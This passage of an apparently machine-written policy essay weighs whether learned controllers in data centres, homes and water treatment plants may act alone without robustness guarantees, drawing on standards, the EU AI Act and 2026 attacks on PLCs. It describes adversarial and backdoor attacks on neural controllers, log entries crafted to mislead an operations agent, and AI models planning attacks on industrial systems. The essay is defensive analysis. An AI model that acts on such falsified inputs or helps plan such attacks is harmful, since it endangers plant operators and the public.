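The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to fill this gap with *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI. A neural network can perform the safety function itself, as it would if it replaced the server room's thermostat. A conventional safety function can protect equipment that AI controls, as the thermostat does now. Engineers can also use AI to design safety functions.

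TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, engineers can apply existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the required properties and ways to achieve them. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. The cooling network is simple enough to check by hand, so it might belong to Class I. A large language model that made safety decisions would be much closer to Class III. As a technical report, the document provides information but sets no requirements for companies.

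ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, that is meant to go further. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1: Requirements* was registered as a project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to ISO/IEC, the scope also includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, with specific material on machine learning.

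The series is a set of technical specifications, which can contain requirements but need less agreement than a full international standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is still a committee draft in its latest listing, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Companies can prepare for the series, but the draft can still change.

### Advice from nine security agencies

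The most direct official advice on autonomy comes from December 2025 guidance by CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, who warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial environments. They add that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there, partly because these models can invent plausible but false information.

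The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They do not ban learned controllers, and they list uses for AI in local controllers. Their advice leaves room for systems that act too fast for human approval, such as Phaidra's, but does not explain how a company should decide which cases to allow.

They are more specific about testing. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then try the AI in the live plant. They should also attack their own AI systems regularly and include adversarial inputs in their threat models. Buyers should ask vendors for a way to switch AI features off.

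The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required standard of safety or performance. How well this works against an attacker depends on what the operator measures. Suppose the server room's operators switch to conventional control whenever the temperature leaves the 23 to 27 °C range. If they use the network's own thermometer, an attacker who fixes its reading at 24 °C never triggers the switch. With a second thermometer that the attacker cannot reach, they switch about ten minutes after the room starts to warm from 25 °C.

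The guidance sets no numerical level of robustness. Its only performance figures come from an example in which a fictional company uses AI to predict when a generator needs maintenance. The company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and its safety and security requirements include keeping data traffic below 80% of network capacity. False alarms only have to be "rare", and no figure concerns altered inputs. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Following the guidance is voluntary.

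### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for control systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws already regulate, if the product needs an independent assessment. The second covers a list of uses, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

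Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that definition, effective 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

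For infrastructure, the draft guidelines add that the operator must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the same AI system falls outside this category when a company without that status uses it. The European Commission gives examples of where it would draw the line:

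| What the AI does | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly prevents injury and damage |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Senses pressure in a drinking-water system | Yes | It is a safety component of the water supply |
| Predicts the load on a digital network | No | It only improves service |
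| Predicts maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The last example shows how narrow the category is. The Commission accepts that wrong forecasts could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, yet would not classify the system as high-risk. These examples come from a draft published in May 2026, before the new definition became law, so the final version may differ.

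The cooling network would probably fall outside the category if a separate thermostat protected the servers, for the same reason as the pipeline system. Without the thermostat, the answer is less clear, because the general definition covers danger to property, but the exception that brings optimisation systems back in mentions only health and safety. A company might argue that a network that can ruin servers but cannot injure anyone is still only an optimisation system.

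The draft excludes systems that manage trouble tickets or optimise networks. It would probably also exclude an operations agent that repairs an online shop's payment program, because that agent protects no physical infrastructure.

A good argument for this approach is that it gives companies a reason to install protection that does not depend on AI. But it also means the Act may not cover many of the learned controllers already in service, and a company that classifies its controller as an optimiser has to be right about what happens when the controller fails.

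### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

*Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It gives no figure for any of them. Companies must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to state how robust those systems are.

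*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes resistance to attacks from resistance to ordinary changes in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers them in separate paragraphs. The first requires systems to be as resilient "as possible" to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The second requires measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs "where appropriate". A company could respond with a robustness certificate, adversarial training, or a second sensor, and the article does not rank these options.

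Article 9 requires a company to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The company chooses the metrics and probability thresholds beforehand, and the thresholds must suit the system's purpose. As with the safety integrity levels, a test against such a threshold provides little evidence of how the system would respond to an attacker unless the testers also search for harmful inputs.

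The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight that matches the system's risks and degree of autonomy, but the Act does not require a person to approve each action. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no comparable rule for opening a valve. Omitting that rule is sensible for fast control loops, but a plant with no safe way to stop needs a planned fallback before its stop button is useful.

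The requirements do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said the technical standards that companies would need were late. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could install a high-risk controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Articles 14 and 15.

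### Connected devices and machinery

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network, so it applies to many IoT sensors and controllers, whether or not they contain AI. Its main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess risks, sell products without known exploitable weaknesses, supply security updates, and protect data and commands against unauthorised changes. The last duty is particularly relevant to learned controllers because it makes sensor readings harder to falsify in transit, but it cannot stop someone from manipulating what the sensor measures, for example by holding a cold object against a thermometer.

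The two laws overlap. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including the one on adversarial inputs. A manufacturer's own risk assessment may therefore determine how much work goes into resisting those inputs. But the introductory text of the Cyber Resilience Act names adversarial attacks among the risks to consider for such systems.

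The amendment moved industrial machines out of the AI Act's main procedure and into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. The Commission must add requirements equivalent to those for high-risk AI, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already requires an independent assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before the manufacturer installs it.

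### Proof, testing or the company's own judgement

IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring formal proof, but only for software that performs a safety function. Even at SIL 4, a developer can justify using other methods. The AI-specific rules rely on testing and on judgements about risk.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Formal proof | Testing | Who decides how much resistance to attack is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
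| IEC 61508 | Where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Required | Engineers, after analysing the threats |
| TR 5469 | No | Not required | Not required | No one, as it only provides information |
| Agencies' guidance | No | Not required | Recommended, including simulated attacks | The operator |
| EU AI Act | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Required, against thresholds the company defines | The company, subject to checks by authorities |
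| Cyber Resilience Act | From December 2027 | Not required | Required | The manufacturer, based on its risk assessment |

Leaving the required level of robustness open has advantages. No single figure could suit both a fan and a chemical reactor, and a general duty to prove robustness would rule out large networks that no verifier can handle, even where a simple safeguard makes them harmless. But two companies with the same controller can reach very different conclusions about what is "appropriate", and may learn who was right only after an accident or an inspection. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. Until these exist, operators who want a definite standard have to write their own.

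## Is autonomous operation without robustness guarantees too risky?

Autonomous operation without robustness guarantees is too risky where false data could lead to grave harm before an independent safeguard stops it, as in the chemical treatment of drinking water. For a home thermostat or a well-protected server room, ordinary safeguards can make the risk acceptable even if nobody has verified the neural network.

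### The argument and the people behind it

The case against letting these systems act alone has five steps:

1. Altered inputs can make a learned controller or an operations agent take harmful actions.
2. Someone who is able to alter those inputs will try.
3. The harm would be grave or irreversible.
4. Nothing else would stop it.
5. The system should therefore not act alone until someone has verified its robustness.

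Experiments have shown that altered inputs can make both learned controllers and operations agents take harmful actions. Whether the claims about attackers, harm and protection hold depends more on the system. For example, Ma and colleagues stress that AI acting in the physical world can do irreversible damage. A car crash can do such damage, but a room that gets 2 °C too warm can cool down again.

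The conclusion also depends on two unlisted assumptions, that verification would remove a good part of the risk and that waiting for it would do less harm than the attacks it would prevent.

Several authors support at least part of the argument. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that pressure from boards and investors is cutting short the testing of AI that controls physical equipment. Lee wants operators to test this AI as strictly as other control systems and to remain able to run their plants without it. Lee heads Dragos, an industrial security company that would gain business from such caution. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* comes closer to the conclusion because it treats resistance to small input changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses.

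Researchers on the other side don't deny that neural networks are fragile, but they rely on other protection, such as the safety mechanisms around Google's cooling system that Gamble and Gao describe, or the simple monitor and backup controller of Nesti and colleagues. The main disagreement is therefore whether such protection still works when an attacker tries to defeat it.

### What attackers did in 2026

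There is now strong evidence that someone will try to attack water and energy systems. From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven US states reported attacks on their programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control some equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*.

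Attackers targeted more than 100 water and wastewater systems in July alone, according to CISA. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that they usually got in through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) notes that they targeted even organisations with mature security programmes.

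Another campaign came closer to defeating safety equipment. FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers who copied the program files from PLCs and altered them. At one site they left in place the instructions that ran the equipment but overrode those that kept it within safe limits. The attackers also disabled shutdown and alarm functions and falsified the data on operators' screens, so a plant could become unsafe without its operators noticing.

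In December 2025, a group called ELECTRUM also attacked energy systems in Poland, including software that manages renewable power. Lee points out that companies are introducing AI to optimise this kind of infrastructure. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. Sabin describes the disruption from the recent attacks as limited.

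### How AI helps the attackers

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned in August that attackers are using AI to write programs that break into Siemens PLCs. These programs imitate legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a PLC's memory. The targeted models include controllers built for safety functions. The US agencies think the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing for later disruption. AI has greatly reduced the time and expertise the attackers need, but they still depend on known software flaws, weak passwords and devices exposed to the internet.

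Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find and target the control systems of a Mexican water utility. The intruder got into the utility's office network but failed to reach the control network, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. In early December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

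Tests suggest that such attempts will become more capable. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three models produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best model with freely downloadable weights, which anyone can run without a company watching for misuse, succeeded 36.2% of the time.

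A plan may still fail when someone tries it. In a harder test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos had to carry out an attack on a simulated industrial control system and succeeded in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AI systems could complete part of a set of realistic attack tasks, including moving through company-like networks, which is the stage before the one where the intruder in Mexico failed.

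Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that attackers currently benefit more, because they need only one flaw and defenders cannot fix them all in time. This seems especially true of industrial plants, where installing an update may mean stopping production.

### Has anyone attacked a learned controller?

None of these incident reports describes an attacker feeding false data to a learned plant controller. In the United States, the attackers took over conventional PLCs, and in Mexico, the intruder used AI as a tool rather than targeting it. The attacks on learned controllers and operations agents described in earlier sections were experiments or demonstrations.

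Google says it has not seen advanced hacking groups, which often work for governments, attack frontier AI models or generative AI products directly. It has often stopped private companies that tried to copy its models by collecting the models' answers. Such copies, like the substitute network of Broda-Milian and colleagues, could help attackers design false inputs. But Google's statement concerns large commercial models, not the small networks that control plants.

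The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. Few learned controllers are documented, and attackers have had easier targets. A successful attack might also look like a malfunction. Lee says that many industrial companies collect too little data from their plants to work out why something went wrong, and that AI will make this harder.

Attackers have also already gained much of the access they would need. Someone who can write to a PLC's memory can probably change the measurements stored there, and a learned controller that takes its readings from that PLC would then act on the false values. The events of 2026 show that capable attackers are trying to get into such plants, but not that they would choose to fool a neural network once inside.

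### Easier ways to cause harm

If a plant's PLCs are exposed to the internet, its operators should disconnect them before working on the neural network's robustness, because an attacker who controls the PLCs can open a valve directly. Suppose the plant has a 2% yearly chance of serious harm through an exposed PLC and a 0.1% chance through false readings sent to its learned controller. Even a proof that the controller withstands all false readings would only lower the total risk from about 2.1% to about 2%.

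Once they have done so, the other risk matters more. If the first figure falls to 0.05%, false readings account for two-thirds of the remaining risk. False readings can also get past defences that stop other attacks. The FBI and EPA advise operators to keep a PLC's key switch in the position that blocks changes to its program, but this doesn't stop a false measurement from reaching the program. An attacker can plant some false inputs, such as text in a website's logs, without access to the internal network.

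### Conventional controllers and people fail too

The PLCs in the 2026 attacks ran conventional programs, and the falsified screens were meant to inform human operators. Using conventional software or human oversight instead of a neural network does not by itself make a system safe.

A fair comparison therefore looks at the extra risk from the learned controller:

extra risk = chance of harm with the learned controller − chance of harm with whatever it replaces

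A stuck thermometer would mislead a conventional controller too, so using a neural network instead adds almost no risk in that case. It could even reduce the risk at a plant where tired staff used to set valves by hand around the clock. The added risk is larger for attacks that exploit the neural network itself, such as a backdoor or many small, carefully chosen errors in its inputs. A simple rule based on one reliable sensor has neither weakness, although someone can still replace the rule with another program.

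Learned controllers also make it harder to recover from tampering. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to compare the program in each PLC with a known good copy. When investigators examined the altered file from the Iranian-affiliated campaign, they could see which safety instructions the new logic overrode. Engineers can also detect changes to a network's weights by comparing them with a saved copy, but they might struggle to work out what the changes do. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor that the attacker planted before the copy was saved.

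This objection shows that a learned controller doesn't have to be perfectly robust to replace something imperfect, but operators still need to find out whether the controller is worse than what it replaces.

### What waiting costs

Keeping a learned controller out of service means giving up its energy savings. If those savings equalled 1% of the servers' energy use, as in one of the Chinese server rooms, the example server room would save 80 watts, or about 700 kWh a year, worth $70 at $0.10 per kWh.

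Suppose the servers would cost $200,000 to replace. A saving of $70 a year then justifies an extra risk of losing them of at most 70 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 2,900 a year. If a separate thermostat prevents the damage 99 times out of 100, and the attacker cannot disable it first, the owner could tolerate a dangerous failure of the controller about once every 29 years. A larger data centre saves more but has more to lose, so the ratio may be similar. The calculation covers only money, and the owner should not use it to trade a small saving against someone's life.

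The case for speed is stronger when an attack is already under way. In its December notice, the FBI warns that AI agents make decisions faster than people. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI therefore wants organisations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and have staff review the response later. The FBI still wants a person to approve payments.

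Fixed rules can cancel a credential, so automatic containment does not require an unverified language model. But any automatic response gives attackers something to exploit. If one suspicious message is enough to isolate an online shop's payment program, an attacker can send that message to stop the shop from taking payments. Attackers may also be able to deceive an agent that interprets logs. The FBI found that they sometimes label their own traffic "authorized" or "security-scan", which an agent could mistake for permission.

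While engineers study a controller and wait for a guarantee, it can still give advice or act within a narrow range. Some of the closed-loop proofs for small controllers in ARCH-COMP took only seconds to compute, though building an accurate model of the plant can take much longer. But nobody knows how to prove that an operations agent built on a large language model will choose the right repair, so the wait for such a proof could be indefinite.

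### False confidence in certificates

Cullen and colleagues fear that users who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other protection. Ma and colleagues argue that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. They conclude that checking an action in advance or certifying a control policy is "fundamentally insufficient".

Their criticism is convincing when a certificate covers only the network's output. For example, setting the cooling to 6 kW is harmless when the server room is at 24 °C but dangerous at 31 °C. The criticism applies less well to a closed-loop guarantee, which already accounts for the plant's state. Such a guarantee can still mislead if its assumptions fail, so engineers should state them next to the result and monitor whether they hold.

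Testing can also create false confidence. The US Department of Energy's Mjölnir testbed attacks AI models meant for energy systems and measures how easily they go wrong. This helps a utility choose between models, but it measures only empirical robustness. For language models, the department warns that results on a fixed set of test questions may not hold once a system's surroundings change. A second tool, Stormbreaker, therefore runs tests across many configurations and environments.

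The danger of false confidence is a poor reason to forgo proof, because an operator with no certificate may be just as confident after a year without accidents. Describing the evidence accurately is a better response to that danger.

### Four systems compared

The same argument leads to different answers for different systems. The ratings below are judgements about typical installations, and a particular site could be better or worse.

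| | Home thermostat | Data-centre cooling | Automatic server repair | Chemical dosing of drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually discomfort and higher bills | Ruined equipment, lost services | Outages, lost or stolen data | Illness across a town |
| Reversible? | Usually | Only before damage occurs | Restarts are, data theft is not | Not after people drink the water |
| Time before harm | Hours | Minutes, sometimes less | Seconds | Minutes to hours |
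| Attacker's access | Online account or manufacturer's servers | Building network or sensors | Often just a public website | Exposed PLCs, modems or sensors |
| Independent protection | Fixed limits, cut-outs in the heater | Separate thermostat, automatic server shutdown | Restricted permissions, backups | Pump limits, separate chemical sensor, storage tank |
| Does the argument hold? | Rarely, as the harm is seldom grave | Only if independent protection is missing or too slow | For powerful or irreversible actions | Yes, unless independent protection is very strong |

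For a single home thermostat, the claim about grave harm is usually false. A false reading might leave the house cold for an evening, and the residents would notice. A frail person living alone could be in danger, so the thermostat needs a minimum temperature that the learned part cannot override. A useful test would show that the device enforces this minimum regardless of the network's output or the main sensor's reading. To enforce it when the main sensor is wrong, the device needs a separate sensor.

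The harm is greater if an attacker controls many homes at once. If 500,000 heat pumps switched on together, each drawing 3 kW, they would add 1.5 GW of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Certifying each home's neural network would not prevent this, because every network might be responding correctly to the same false electricity price. The manufacturer should instead show that its servers and updates are secure, and that the devices spread large changes over time.

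In data-centre cooling, the claim that nothing else would stop the harm is usually weak, because a separate thermostat can often step in. Engineers should test this by holding the neural network's cooling at its minimum and measuring how quickly the thermostat restores a safe temperature. They also need to check that the two systems share no sensor or network connection that an attacker could use to defeat both. Faster cooling systems leave a backup less time to act. If an independent safeguard cannot act before the equipment overheats, the argument is strong again and the owner needs a closed-loop guarantee for the controller itself.

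The evidence that attackers could alter a system's inputs, and would be willing to, is strongest for automatic server repair. Outsiders can write to the logs, and attackers already use automated tools against computer networks. The agent's permissions determine whether anything else would stop the harm, since an agent limited to a few restarts an hour is far less dangerous than one that can delete databases.

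The evidence therefore has to be about the agent's limits. Staff should try forbidden actions from the agent's account, restore a backup that the agent cannot reach, and attack the agent with log entries that they revise after each failed attempt. These tests can support autonomy for restarts and similar repairs, but not for irreversible actions, even if the agent resists every attack, because a later one may succeed.

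Chemical dosing of drinking water is the case where all four claims are most likely to hold. No altered chemical doses appear in the incident reports from 2026, but some of the attackers disabled shutdown and alarm functions in PLCs. Protection that runs on the same PLC as the dosing program therefore doesn't count as independent.

Suppose a learned controller controls the chlorine pump at a plant that treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. At 2 kg of chlorine an hour, each litre receives 2 mg. If an attacker makes the chlorine sensor read low, the controller adds more chlorine. If the pump physically cannot deliver more than 4 kg an hour, the dose cannot exceed 4 mg per litre at that flow. But if the flow falls to 250 cubic metres an hour at night, the same pump can deliver 16 mg per litre. A safe limit therefore has to change with the flow, which requires a flow meter whose readings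 the attacker cannot falsify.

Limiting the pump also doesn't prevent the opposite attack, in which a falsely high sensor reading makes the controller add too little chlorine and germs may survive. Shutting off the water is not a simple fallback, because the FBI and EPA warn that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. A second chlorine sensor between the pump and a 2,000-cubic-metre storage tank would give staff up to two hours to react before badly treated water reached customers, or less if the water took a direct path through the tank.

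Before such a controller acts alone, engineers should prove that it keeps the dose within safe limits across the plant's full range of flows. The proof should allow for any sensor error that the second sensor would miss. They should also test the second sensor's alarm and have staff practise dosing by hand. A dosing controller may need only a few inputs, such as flow, temperature and chlorine level, in which case existing verifiers can handle the network. It may be harder to model how quickly chlorine reacts with the river water, whose contents vary from day to day.
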